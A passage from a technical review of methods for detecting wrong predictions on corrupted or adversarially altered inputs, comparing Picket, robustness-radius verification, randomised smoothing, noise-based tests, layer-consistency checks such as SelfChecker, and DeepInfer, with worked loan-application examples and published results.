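Any of these differences could explain the 0.129 gap between Picket and the loss-only detector, but the raw features alone may account for much of it. Like the loss-only detector, the RVAE method doesn't use raw features, but it learns from the protected model's victim samples and has a separate detector for each prediction. On Adult under low random noise with logistic regression, it scored 0.656, against 0.839 for the raw-feature method. It measures damage differently from PicketNet, so it isn't an exact parallel to the loss-only detector. But a detector can have all the labels it needs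 from the model and still do badly because it lacks the query's raw values.

The unified detector gives a cleaner comparison because it has the same inputs as Picket and learns from victim samples of the same model. The gap of 0.178 therefore comes from ignoring the prediction f(x). Its score of 0.6710 is about what it would get by flagging everything. For the lender, a low, badly fitting income is a warning sign only after a refusal, and a high one only after an approval. A single logistic regression has one coefficient for income and one for its loss, so it can't apply a different rule in each case.

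Some of this gap is due to the simplicity of logistic regression. A more flexible classifier could in principle infer the model's prediction from the raw features and treat the two cases differently. But for detectors as simple as these, knowing the model's answer on the query helps far more than knowing the reconstruction losses. It also requires no extra computation, since the model produces its answer anyway.

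### The missing control

It remains unclear whether Picket's detectors need victim samples from the particular model they protect. An experiment could train the detectors on model B's victim samples and test them on model A's. The features, losses and type of classifier would stay the same, and A's prediction would still determine which detector checks each query. The gap in performance between these detectors and ones trained on A's victim samples would measure how much the labels from A contribute. If the gap were small, a lender could keep one set of detectors through many model updates.

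The outcome would depend heavily on the two models. Two linear models trained on the same table may fail on almost the same corrupted rows, in which case a successful transfer would prove little. The altered loan records described earlier suggest how far results could differ. If a check flagged every record altered to fool the neural network RLN, XGBoost would be wrong on about 88% of the flagged records, but STG on only 36%. STG was already wrong on 34% of the clean records, so the alterations probably didn't cause most of its errors.

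The way the test set is built allows a simpler explanation of Picket's scores, which also needs to be ruled out. Each task has two possible labels. The good queries all have f(x) = y, and the victim samples all have f(x) ≠ y. So among the applicants the lender's model refuses, the victims are exactly those who should have been approved. A detector for refusals can therefore get a perfect score by predicting the true label y, without knowing anything else about the model.

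This suggests a second control: train an ordinary classifier to predict y from artificially damaged records, without using f in training, and flag a query whenever the classifier disagrees with f(x). Such a classifier would learn, for example, to rely on tax as well as income because either may be wrong. None of the eight methods does this. The nearest-neighbour method comes closest, but it compares f's prediction for the query with f's predictions for similar records, so both come from the same model.

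Picket's detectors have an advantage over a general second opinion because half of their training examples are records that f gets wrong, so they can concentrate on the regions where f is weak. This is the part of Picket that best fits the description "knowledge of the model's noise tolerance", but how much it helps is unknown. The published scores support only the narrower claim that a detector using the model's prediction and the values in the query does much better than one that only adds up signs of damage.

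### Natural errors, real errors and running time

The test sets leave out natural errors, which are common. Logistic regression trained on clean data misclassified 18% of the clean test rows on Adult, 21% on Titanic, 23% on Marketing, 25% on Wine and 26% on Restaurant. Victim samples are rarer in live use than in these balanced test sets, so natural errors could easily outnumber them. A detector that acts partly as a second opinion on y will also flag some natural errors, and F1 on these test sets doesn't measure how often.

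Most of the noise is also synthetic. Schelter and colleagues say from experience that methods for detecting and handling data errors are difficult to evaluate in a broadly valid way. Liu and colleagues tried Food, a dataset with real errors, but it produced too few victim samples to test the detectors. They still measured how well reconstruction losses find damaged rows in a training table. The AUROC was 0.551 on Food, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, and the three competing outlier detectors did slightly worse. With simulated common errors, the AUROC was 0.898 on Restaurant and 0.731 on Titanic. If the losses hardly differ between a table's damaged and clean rows, they can't add much to a victim-sample detector for that table, although the raw features may still help.

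Using the losses also adds time, for a small average gain. Adult was the slowest dataset, at 0.43 seconds per 100 queries, compared with 0.001 seconds for the downstream logistic regression to make its predictions. That is 4.3 milliseconds per query if the operator can wait for a full batch. A query that arrives alone could take longer, because graphics processors gain much of their speed by handling many inputs at once. The raw-feature method skips this step, but on Adult under medium random noise its F1 was 0.8352, compared with 0.8602 when the losses were included.

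In tests on synthetic tables with 2 to 20 columns, PicketNet's training time grew roughly with the square of the number of columns, because the network compares every column with every other. Liu and colleagues suggest splitting a very wide table into groups of correlated columns and running PicketNet on each group. For the lender, income and tax would have to stay in the same group, because the mismatch between them reveals the clerk's mistake.

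## Can a check test how stable the prediction is around the query?

Picket learns from artificial corruption, so it depends on its designers' guess about what real corruption looks like. Another family of checks doesn't need that guess. These checks make small changes to the live query, run or analyse the model on the changed versions, and flag the query if the prediction is unstable. This can catch a corruption that only just moved an input across the decision boundary, because the input is still close to the boundary and another small change may move it back.

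### Measuring the radius with a verifier

Liu, Chen and colleagues propose rejecting queries with a small robustness radius. Neural networks have no simple formula for this radius like the linear model's |s|/‖w‖, so the method needs a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every input within a given distance of x.

A binary search turns the verifier's results into a radius. Suppose the true radius of an image is 0.0227. The search begins with the range 0 to 0.256 and runs the verifier at the midpoint, 0.128. The proof fails there, and again at 0.064 and 0.032, but succeeds at 0.016. Four more runs, at 0.024, 0.020, 0.022 and 0.023, narrow the radius to between 0.022 and 0.023.

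Given enough time, a complete verifier always determines whether the prediction can change, but that time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. On a network of only 100 neurons, Liu, Chen and colleagues needed 11 seconds per run on average, or about a minute and a half for the eight runs above.

An incomplete verifier is faster because it works with ranges. It starts with the range of values allowed for each pixel and works out a range for each neuron, through to the final scores. If the predicted class scores higher than every other class throughout those ranges, the prediction can't change. The ranges are usually too wide because the method doesn't fully track how values depend on each other. In its simplest form, it gives x − x a range of −1 to 1 when x lies between 0 and 1, although x − x is always 0. A successful proof is therefore reliable, but a failed one doesn't show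 that the prediction can change, and the search tends to underestimate the radius. On the 100-neuron network, the approximate radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones, apart from some estimates of zero, and each run took about a quarter of a second.

With a fixed threshold, the check needs only one run per query, at that threshold. Liu, Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds on a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits with 98.62% accuracy. The table gives the share of images the check rejected, out of 100 of each kind.

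| Threshold | Correctly classified | Natural errors | One-step attack, size 0.1 | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0% | 49% | 62% | 89% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.014 | 13% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Despite the good results in the middle row, about three out of four alarms on untampered digits would be false at a threshold of 0.010, because natural errors are rare on this task. Among 10,000 untampered digits, the network would get about 138 wrong and 9,862 right. The check would flag about 104 of the errors and 296 of the correct predictions.

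The method did much worse on the network for small colour photographs described earlier. On two other networks for the same photographs, images altered in one step had slightly larger average radii than correctly classified ones (0.0029 against 0.0025, and 0.0009 against 0.0008). These averages come from only ten images of each kind, but if they are typical, no threshold on the radius could work well.

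### What verification costs now

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2020. Liu, Chen and colleagues couldn't compute exact radii for their digit-reading convolutional network even in several days. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for larger networks from α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier. It had up to 1,000 seconds to decide whether any change of a given size to the pixels could alter the prediction. The last column of the table is calculated from the two accuracy columns.

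| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Right and proved stable | Undecided after 1,000 s | Right predictions without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 38% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 33% |

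The verifier reached a decision on most images, but a check that flagged every prediction without a proof of stability would flag between 21% and 38% of the correct predictions (last column). These networks were trained to be stable and easy to verify, so the check would probably flag even more correct predictions from ordinary networks.

The competition also included small vision transformers, which use self-attention. They have two or three layers and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The competition allowed up to 100 seconds per image, which would be feasible in an overnight batch but too long for an applicant waiting on a website.

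A faster method does most of the work before deployment. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, compute a number L for each pair of classes, an upper limit on how fast the gap between their scores can change as the input changes. If the predicted class leads another by a gap g, no change of length ε can close that gap as long as

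g > ε·L

Suppose the leading class scores 4.0, the next scores 1.5 and L is 5. A change of length 0.3 can reduce the gap of 2.5 by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so the leading class stays ahead. The live check takes one subtraction and one comparison for each rival class. It took about 8 milliseconds on a 2021 laptop, including reading and printing, regardless of network size. Tobler and colleagues cite median times of 10 milliseconds to 7.3 seconds for other methods on comparable networks.

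The preparation took 17 minutes for a network that reads digits and 19 hours for one that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The method needs networks trained to keep L small. This version handles only a simple type of network, which reached 57.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. More advanced networks trained in a similar way are about 30 percentage points more accurate, but they have no formally verified program to check them.

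That last condition matters because Tobler and colleagues found serious bugs in an earlier program of this kind. The program certified nearly all of 10,000 digits as stable against changes of length up to 1.58 on a network whose weights they had manipulated. They then found changes within that limit that altered the prediction for 8,682 of the certified digits.

Randomised smoothing, another certification method, needs no analysis of the network's weights. The operator adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the query, runs the model on each, and takes the most common prediction as the answer. If that prediction would win a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, no change to the query shorter than

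σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. For a linear model, this formula gives exactly |s|/‖w‖, so the share of noisy copies that keep the prediction contains the same information as the distance to the boundary.

The operator has to estimate p from a limited number of runs. If all of them agree, 100 runs can certify a distance of 1.50σ with 99.9% confidence, 1,000 runs 2.46σ, and 100,000 runs 3.81σ. The time this takes therefore depends mainly on how fast the model runs and how many copies it can process at once. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the operator has to use the vote as the answer instead of the model's original prediction.

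Robotics researchers use verification differently, to check that a controller's actions are safe. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a system whose designers verify regions of the input space before deployment. While the robot is running, the system only has to check whether the current state lies in a verified region. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) instead runs a verifier during operation to check a short period ahead, and reports minimal overhead in a simulated satellite rendezvous. In both cases, engineers can write down what counts as unsafe. A lender can't write a comparable rule for wrong refusals, because it would need to know whether the applicant would have repaid.

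### Adding noise and making harmless changes

It takes less computation to run the model on a few altered copies of the input and compare the results, without proving anything about other possible alterations. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) adds random noise to an image and measures how the model's scores change. This method did poorly on tabular data in the Picket experiments.

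Let y be the predicted class and z another class. The test measures the average change in the gap between their scores when noise η is added:

g = average of [(f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)) − (f_z(x) − f_y(x))]

Here f_z(x) is the score for class z. Suppose a network gives an image 7 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", so that "dog" trails by 2. When noise is added, "dog" trails by 0.5 on average, so g is 1.5. If noise on genuine cat pictures produces an average shift of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the shift of 1.5 is 4.3 standard deviations above that average. The test flags the image if the standardised shift exceeds a threshold for any class z.

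Roth and colleagues ran the test on eight image networks, using PGD, the small-step attack also used to test Picket, to alter the images. The test caught 93.8% to 99.9% of the altered images and flagged 0.2% to 1.9% of the clean ones. Noise tended to move the scores of altered images back towards the original class, but usually not far enough to restore the original prediction, so a test that compared only the predictions would have caught far fewer of them.

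The method can't work on a linear model, because noise η changes the score by w·η, which averages zero for every query. The expected shift is therefore the same for a clean record and a victim sample, and any difference in the measured shift is due to chance. Two of the three models in the Picket experiments were linear.

Feature squeezing compares the model's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy, for example one with fewer colours or some blur, and flags the image if the two outputs differ greatly. Roth and colleagues quote CIFAR-10 results in which it caught 100% of images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack but only 55% of those altered by PGD, with false alarms on fewer than 5% of clean images in both cases.

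For text, the natural changes to try are in spelling, punctuation or wording. If a change doesn't affect the right answer but changes the model's prediction, at least one of the two predictions must be wrong. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) measured how often this happens in a model that sorts patients' messages by urgency. The messages are in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. Capitalisation changed the prediction for 31.5% of 200 messages, a single typo for 21.0%, and removing the punctuation for 5.0%. Extra spaces changed none.

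All 200 messages came from nine source sentences, so these rates may not hold for other messages. Bayizere also declines to say what caused the changes. One possible cause is that the training data contained no capitalised messages or typos. Another is that the model's tokenizer, which splits text into units before the model processes it, treats capitals as different characters. The model was also never more than 55% confident in its "critical" predictions, so small changes could easily reverse them.

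Bayizere proposes a check, not yet built, that would run the model on the message and on a copy without capitals or punctuation, and send the message to a person if the predictions differ. This would roughly double the time per message. The check would detect some effects of capitalisation, but it could easily miss a misspelling that had already changed the predicted urgency, because removing capitals and punctuation doesn't correct typos.

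A verifier can cover more variations than a program can try one by one. A text task in the 2026 competition starts with altered versions of a sentence, turns each into a list of 30 numbers, and takes the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier then has 20 seconds to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the larger language model that turns sentences into numbers, and a new misspelling may fall outside the box.

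### Predictions that are stable and wrong

All these checks can miss a corruption that moves the query far into the wrong region. Suppose the lender flags an application if changing the typed income by less than $10,000 would reverse the decision. For a $150,000 loan, the model approves an application if the typed income is at least $37,500. Assume this cutoff gives the right decision whenever the typed income is correct.

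| True income | Typed income | Decision | Change needed to reverse it | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $36,000 | refuse | $1,500 | flag | error caught |
| $45,000 | $45,000 | approve | $7,500 | flag | false alarm |
| $60,000 | $5,000 | refuse | $32,500 | release | error missed |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | refuse | $32,500 | release | correctly released |

The check catches the small error but misses the large one, because $5,000 is far from the limit. Raising the threshold above $32,500 would catch the large error, but would also flag every applicant with an income between $5,000 and $70,000. The model receives the same input for the last two applications, so no test of its stability can tell them apart.

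For linear models, radius and confidence both rise with the margin, so they rank queries in the same order. The confidence results in the Picket experiments are therefore indirect evidence of roughly how well a radius check would have worked. On Wine and Adult, the confidence check was little or no better than flagging everything.

Neural networks also make stable errors on undamaged inputs. Tobler and colleagues report how many test images their program certified and how many of those were classified correctly. The difference is the number of stable errors. The rates below are calculated from those figures and assume that an operator flags every image without a certificate.

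| Images and distance tested | Accuracy | Natural errors flagged | Right predictions flagged | Errors among images let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 98.4% | 79% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Clothing, 0.25 | 89.1% | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7% | 76% | 38% | 22% |

On CIFAR-10, more than a fifth of certified predictions are wrong. Their certificates are still valid, because a certificate only guarantees that nearby images get the same prediction.

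Deliberate changes can also produce stable errors. On one of their CIFAR-10 networks, Roth and colleagues found that images altered by PGD were on average 0.37 from the nearest boundary, compared with 0.27 for natural images. A check that rejected images near the boundary would therefore tend to reject more natural images than altered ones. PGD keeps making the error worse within a fixed limit on the size of the change, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack stops just across the boundary.

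The noise test still caught most of these PGD images, because it measures the direction the scores move as well as how easily the prediction changes. But this depends on the original being close by. In one measurement, the altered images were about 13 times closer to their originals than to any other image in the dataset. The clerk's record with an income of 5 is not close to its clean version in this way. It may be much closer to the records of people who really earn $5,000, so there is no reason to expect small amounts of noise to move its scores towards "approve".

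Predictions can also be stable when the whole system has failed. When Bayizere loaded the Kinyarwanda model without its tokenizer files, the program reported no error, but it treated every word as unknown and gave the same default answer each time. Changing capitals or punctuation would not change that answer. Bayizere says the proposed check detects unstable predictions, not wrong ones.

Trying changes that match likely mistakes, even large ones, can reduce the problem. If clerks sometimes enter monthly income, the lender's program could multiply the typed 5 by 12 and run the model again, which would change the result from "refuse" to "approve". In effect, the program tries a possible clean value, as in the ideal rule described earlier. But the same change would reverse the decision for many people who really earn $5,000, so the check would also need evidence that the entry is wrong, such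 as a tax payment that doesn't fit the income.

### When someone chooses the corruption to avoid detection

Unlike a clerk who makes a mistake, an attacker can look for an input that fools both the model and the check. Roth and colleagues repeated their test with attacks designed to withstand the noise their method adds. The table gives the share of altered images the method caught, with false alarms on clean images in brackets.

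| CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary attack | Attack designed with the test in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 99.1% (0.2%) | 71.4% (4.5%) |
| Seven-layer network | 95.0% (0.8%) | 75.5% (2.8%) |
| Four-layer network | 93.8% (1.4%) | 81.3% (4.1%) |

Even these lower rates were too optimistic. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that other researchers later exposed flaws in the test with an attack tailored to it. They attributed the problem to the common misconception that a test which works for certain altered inputs will work for all of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues believe that attackers would struggle to find wrong inputs with a large enough radius, but they didn't test an attack designed to find them.

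*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to expect such failures. It proves that a detector that works against every change up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2. Many researchers had assumed that detecting an altered input must be easier than classifying it correctly.

The detector in this argument either gives a prediction or rejects the input. It succeeds on a clean input x* if it classifies x* correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or still gives the right answer. The classifier works as follows on an input x that lies within ε/2 of x*:

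1. Run the detector on x. If it gives a prediction, return that prediction.
2. If it rejects x, search within ε/2 of x for an input that it accepts, and return the prediction for that input.

The search must find something, because x* itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x*, and within that distance the detector accepts only inputs that it classifies correctly, so the classifier's answer is right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half that number.

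The argument also works in reverse, and the detector it produces is the radius check. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within ε/2 of x*, and the check rejects any query x whose prediction can change within ε/2. If x is within ε of x*, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier is right there. If the check accepts x, the prediction at x matches the prediction at the midpoint, so it is also right.

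In the earlier two-feature example, the clean input was 1.05 from the boundary. A radius check with a threshold of 1 would therefore catch every change up to length 2 that flips the prediction. It would miss the error of 5 in feature 1, which took the score to −7.9. The check also rejects correct predictions on clean inputs that lie too close to the boundary.

Tramèr used the first result to assess 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, one detector's claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% against changes of length 2.9, counting rejected attacks as successes for the detector. This implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of length 1.45, when the best known figure was 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and researchers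 later broke several with stronger attacks.

Passing this comparison doesn't show that a detector is secure. The noise test by Roth and colleagues was one of the two that passed, because its claimed 66% was below the 79% that the best classifier achieved at half the distance. But it turned out to have flaws.

The argument is limited because the search in step 2 can take far too long for a large neural network, so a good detector wouldn't necessarily yield a practical classifier. A detector could still be much easier to build than an equally robust classifier that runs quickly. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computing time to make classifiers much more robust, and that the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of training data. The construction needs no extra data, so a detector that implied a huge improvement in classifier robustness would still be surprising.

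Results with mathematical guarantees fit the predicted factor of two. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 against changes of 4/255 per pixel, and a separately developed detector had 37% against changes of 8/255. When the changes were twice as large, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. Tramèr considers this weaker support than it looks, because extra computing time can improve the guarantees without improving the classifier.

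The proof applies to any distance measure under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, including the number of fields changed on a form. If a lender had a detector that no two false entries could fool, it could in principle build a classifier that gave the right answer despite any one false entry. That classifier would have to predict repayment correctly from the other fields even if the applicant had invented the income. The result does not rule out a useful check for accidental errors, because such a check only needs to catch a clerk's mistakes most of the time, while an attacker can search for a combination that gets through.

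## Do the model's confidence and internal activity reveal a wrong prediction?

The stability checks run or analyse the model on altered versions of the query. The model's ordinary run on the query already produces a score for every class and, in a neural network, a value for every neuron. If these numbers differ when the prediction is wrong, a check can use them to detect the error with little extra computation.

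### Confidence and temperature

A neural classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score for class i, and T is the temperature, normally 1. The model's confidence is the largest probability, and the simplest check flags every prediction whose confidence is below some threshold. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) reports that VGG-16, an image network, had confidence above 80% in 63% of its wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 photographs, so a threshold of 80% would miss those errors.

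Temperature scaling, a standard remedy for overconfidence, divides the model's class scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose the T that minimises the average of −log p on labelled inputs the model hasn't seen, where p is the probability it gives the right class. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. The aim is calibration, which means that about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. Scaling doesn't change which class scores highest, so the predictions stay the same.

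When a model is confidently wrong about a corrupted input, temperature rescaling doesn't make the prediction look doubtful. The table shows the earlier two-feature example, where the clean input had a score of 2.1, at three temperatures.

| Query | Score | Confidence, T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, right | 2.1 | 89% | 67% | 55% |
| Feature 1 lowered by 1.1, wrong | −0.1 | 52% | 51% | 50% |
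| Feature 1 lowered by 5, wrong | −7.9 | 99.96% | 93% | 69% |

At every temperature T, a confidence threshold high enough to flag the large error also flags the clean query. With two classes, confidence depends only on |s|/T, so changing T never changes which of two queries has lower confidence, and the AUROC stays the same. With more classes, the order can shift a little, but T is the same for every query, so it carries no information about whether a particular query is damaged.

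Calibration also describes an average over inputs like those used to choose T. If those inputs were clean, a confidence of 93% means that the model is right on 93% of clean queries with that score. Adding damaged records to the set would probably raise T, but a higher T lowers the model's confidence on every application, including those it classifies correctly. It is therefore unsurprising that calibrated confidence often did no better in the Picket tests than flagging everything.

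### Several models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, often the same network trained several times from different random starting weights. Engineers usually average the models' probabilities and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Unlike changing the temperature, adding a second model can provide new information, because it may use parts of the query that the first does not.

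Suppose income tax is always a quarter of income, and the lender has three models. Model 1 is the usual rule, four times income minus the loan. Model 2 uses sixteen times tax minus the loan, and model 3 uses twice income plus eight times tax minus the loan. All three give the same score when the tax on the form is a quarter of the income. The clerk types an income of 5 instead of 60 but enters the tax of 15 correctly.

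| Application | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip, $150,000 loan | −130 | 90 | −20 | no |
| Slip, $15,000 loan | 5 | 225 | 115 | yes |
| Slip, $300,000 loan | −280 | −60 | −170 | yes |
| True income of $5,000, $150,000 loan | −130 | −130 | −130 | yes |

Disagreement among the three models flags the one victim sample and none of the tolerated slips. It also distinguishes the slip in the victim sample from an applicant who really earns $5,000, which no test of model 1's confidence can do. But this works only because the models rely on different fields. If training had led all three to rely on income, they would all have predicted refusal for the $150,000 loan, and there would have been no disagreement to detect.

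The altered loan records described earlier give a rough idea of how often this happens. On the records altered to fool the neural network RLN, the accuracies of RLN, the random forest and XGBoost add up to less than 20%. Each record has only two possible answers, so these three models must have agreed on the wrong one for at least 80% of the records. The network STG was right on 63.7%, so adding it would have produced disagreement on at least 44%. We can't tell from these accuracies how often the four models disagree on clean records, which would determine the false-alarm rate. An attacker chose these alterations, and ordinary typing errors may be less likely to fool several models at once.

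An ensemble needs no access to any model's internals, but the operator has to train and run every member. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training by running one network several times with random neurons switched off. But the runs share most of their weights, so they may all make the same wrong prediction.

Another approach is to train a second network to estimate confidence. ConfidNet takes the features that the original network extracts and learns to predict the probability that the original network gives to the true class. Xiao and colleagues point out that a well-trained network makes few errors on its own training data, so ConfidNet has few examples of errors to learn from.

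### Do the layers support the answer?

An intermediate layer of a neural network sometimes indicates the right class even though the network's final prediction is wrong. Xiao and colleagues built SelfChecker to look for such conflicts.

It first runs the training images through the network and records each layer's values separately for each class. From these it estimates how common any set of values is for that class, with a method called kernel density estimation. In one dimension, the density at a value v is

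f̂(v) = (1/mh) Σᵢ K((v − vᵢ)/h)

where v₁ to v_m are the recorded values, K is a bell curve and h sets its width. The sum is large if many training values lie near v. For a live query, each layer "votes" for the class under which its current values have the highest density.

In one of the paper's examples, a network with three convolutional layers misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 1. Its layers indicate 1, 6 and 6. Only one layer matches the network's prediction, so SelfChecker raises an alarm. It can also suggest a corrected class.

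Some layers give misleading votes, so SelfChecker chooses which ones to count. For each predicted class, it tries every combination of layers on a labelled validation set and keeps the one with the highest F1 score. A network with 8 layers has 255 combinations, and one with 20 has more than a million. Like Picket, SelfChecker selects its evidence according to the model's prediction.

*DISSECTOR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents a method based on a similar idea, that confidence in the answer should grow from layer to layer if the model can handle the input, while a difficult input leads to confused predictions at the intermediate layers. To measure this, engineers train several small sub-models, each predicting the class from one layer's values.

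Xiao and colleagues compared four methods on ten pairings of an image network and a dataset. SelfOracle, designed for driving video, uses an autoencoder and no information from the network. The table gives averages, and the false-alarm rates for the last three methods are calculated from the individual results.

| Method | Wrong predictions flagged | Right predictions flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
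| SelfChecker | 60.6% | 2.0% | 0.681 |
| ConfidNet | 54.3% | 4.0% | 0.593 |
| Dissector | 60.1% | 7.7% | 0.578 |
| SelfOracle | 10.7% | 5.3% | 0.103 |

SelfChecker caught about as many errors as Dissector with far fewer false alarms. But the comparison leaves out a plain threshold on softmax confidence, the alternative that takes the least compute. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, flagging predictions with confidence below 80% would have caught about 37% of the errors, while SelfChecker caught 49%. Without the threshold's false-alarm rate, we can't tell how much SelfChecker gains from using the model's internal layers.

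SelfChecker added 35 milliseconds per image. Wang and colleagues report 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds for Dissector, but Xiao and colleagues object that this leaves out the time to run the sub-models.

### Damaged and altered images

All the errors in that comparison occurred naturally on ordinary test images. SelfChecker assumes that live inputs resemble the training data, but corrupted inputs may not. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that SelfChecker suits only inputs with a limited shift from the training data, and presents an extension called SelfChecker++.

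When the layers trigger an alarm, SelfChecker++ uses a generative network to make a new image with the same meaning that looks more like the training data, then runs the model on it. In one example, the model classifies a blurred 2 as a 6 but classifies the generated version correctly. This method in effect tries to reconstruct the clean version x*, so it can fail if the generator restores the wrong digit.

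On ordinary test images, SelfChecker++ caught 63.1% of wrong predictions and raised false alarms on 5.8% of correct ones. It detected 70.1% of deliberately altered images on average. The alternative answers it suggested were correct 69.6% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the original SelfChecker.

Wang and colleagues report that Dissector's average area under the curve was 0.998 on altered images, against 0.894 in their main experiments. But in the 2022 tests, SelfChecker++ had an F1 34.5% higher than Dissector's at detecting altered images. These results needn't conflict, because F1 depends on a threshold, unlike area under the curve, and the outcome also depends on the attack. An operator has to choose a threshold before knowing which attack will come, so the 0.998 is a poor guide to how many altered images Dissector would catch in use.

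### Rules over neurons

Prophecy is a tool that extracts rules of the form "if these neurons have values in these ranges, the output has this property" from a trained network. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use it to predict errors. For each layer it uses, Prophecy trains a decision tree on labelled inputs to distinguish those the network got right from those it got wrong, based on the neurons' values. Each tree then classifies a new prediction as right or wrong, and Prophecy uses the majority result, with a tie counted as uncertain.

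Pinconschi and colleagues used only undamaged data, but the labels can come from any inputs, so designers could train the same trees on the artificially corrupted records that Picket makes. The trees would then learn which internal values accompany victim samples and which accompany tolerated corruption.

### From an output condition to an input condition

DeepInfer works in the opposite direction, starting with a condition on the network's output and going back through the layers to find a condition on each input feature. For example, a single layer might take two inputs, compute the score 2x₁ + x₂ and turn it into a probability with a logistic function. The output condition would be a probability of at least 0.95, the level used in the experiments.

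1. Undo the logistic function. The score must be at least ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94.
2. Undo the weights. Many pairs of inputs give a score of 2.94, and the least-squares solution is the shortest of them. It multiplies 2.94 by w/‖w‖², here (2, 1)/5, which gives (1.18, 0.59).
3. Make each number a limit, so that x₁ ≥ 1.18 and x₂ ≥ 0.59.

In a deeper network, these limits become the output condition for the layer before, and the process repeats until it reaches the input. (The example has no constant term. The published rules subtract a layer's constants after step 2, although exact algebra requires subtracting them before it.)

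The limits are only a rough guide. The input (2, 0) has a score of 4, which meets the output condition, but it violates the limit on x₂. If the weight of x₂ were −1 instead of 1, the same steps would give x₁ ≥ 1.18 and x₂ ≥ −0.59. The input (2, 5) satisfies both limits, but its score is −1, which fails the output condition. A confident and correct "no" also fails the condition, because its probability is near 0. Perhaps for these reasons, DeepInfer doesn't reject a query for a single violation. It counts violations on a validation set and compares the query's count with the average.

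For a corrupted query, the limits work much like a range rule with bounds taken from the model. In the input (2, 1), lowering x₂ from 1 to 0 violates a limit but doesn't change the prediction, while an extremely large x₁ violates no limit.

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* tested DeepInfer on 29 small networks for four tabular datasets, covering bank marketing, German credit, house prices and diabetes. For the more accurate networks, it reports an average recall of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for SelfChecker. It also reports that DeepInfer ran 3.27 times as fast as SelfChecker.

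DeepInfer's accuracy figures are much weaker than they look, because "positive" here means a right prediction. A recall of 0.98 means that DeepInfer accepted 98% of the right predictions, and it doesn't measure how many errors were caught. For the first diabetes network, DeepInfer caught one of 34 errors, and its F1 was 0.874, slightly below the 0.875 it would have scored by accepting every prediction. The results also conflict for the fourth diabetes network, where one table shows that DeepInfer marked 116 predictions as incorrect and another shows that it marked none.

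A separate problem with the comparison is that SelfChecker crashed on five of the 29 networks and gave the same verdict on every query for another 15. Its designers built it for image networks with many layers, but most of the 29 had only three or four.

### The 2024 replication

Pinconschi and colleagues tried to reproduce both sets of results, then compared SelfChecker, DeepInfer and Prophecy on the same data. They used the 29 tabular networks and one image network, which classifies CIFAR-10 with 80% accuracy. Two members of the team had helped create Prophecy.

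When Pinconschi and colleagues repeated the original test on the image network, SelfChecker caught 64.0% of the errors with 3.0% false alarms, close to the published 61.9% and 2.0%. They could reproduce only some of DeepInfer's results. One set of counts matched for the diabetes and house-price networks but not for the other two tables. They couldn't reliably reproduce the table with recall and F1, partly because its counts of right and wrong predictions seemed to be reversed.

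SelfChecker needed a change to its density estimates to run on tables. DeepInfer needed a larger change to run on images, and had to start from an inner layer instead of the pixels. Prophecy ran on both tables and images without changes.

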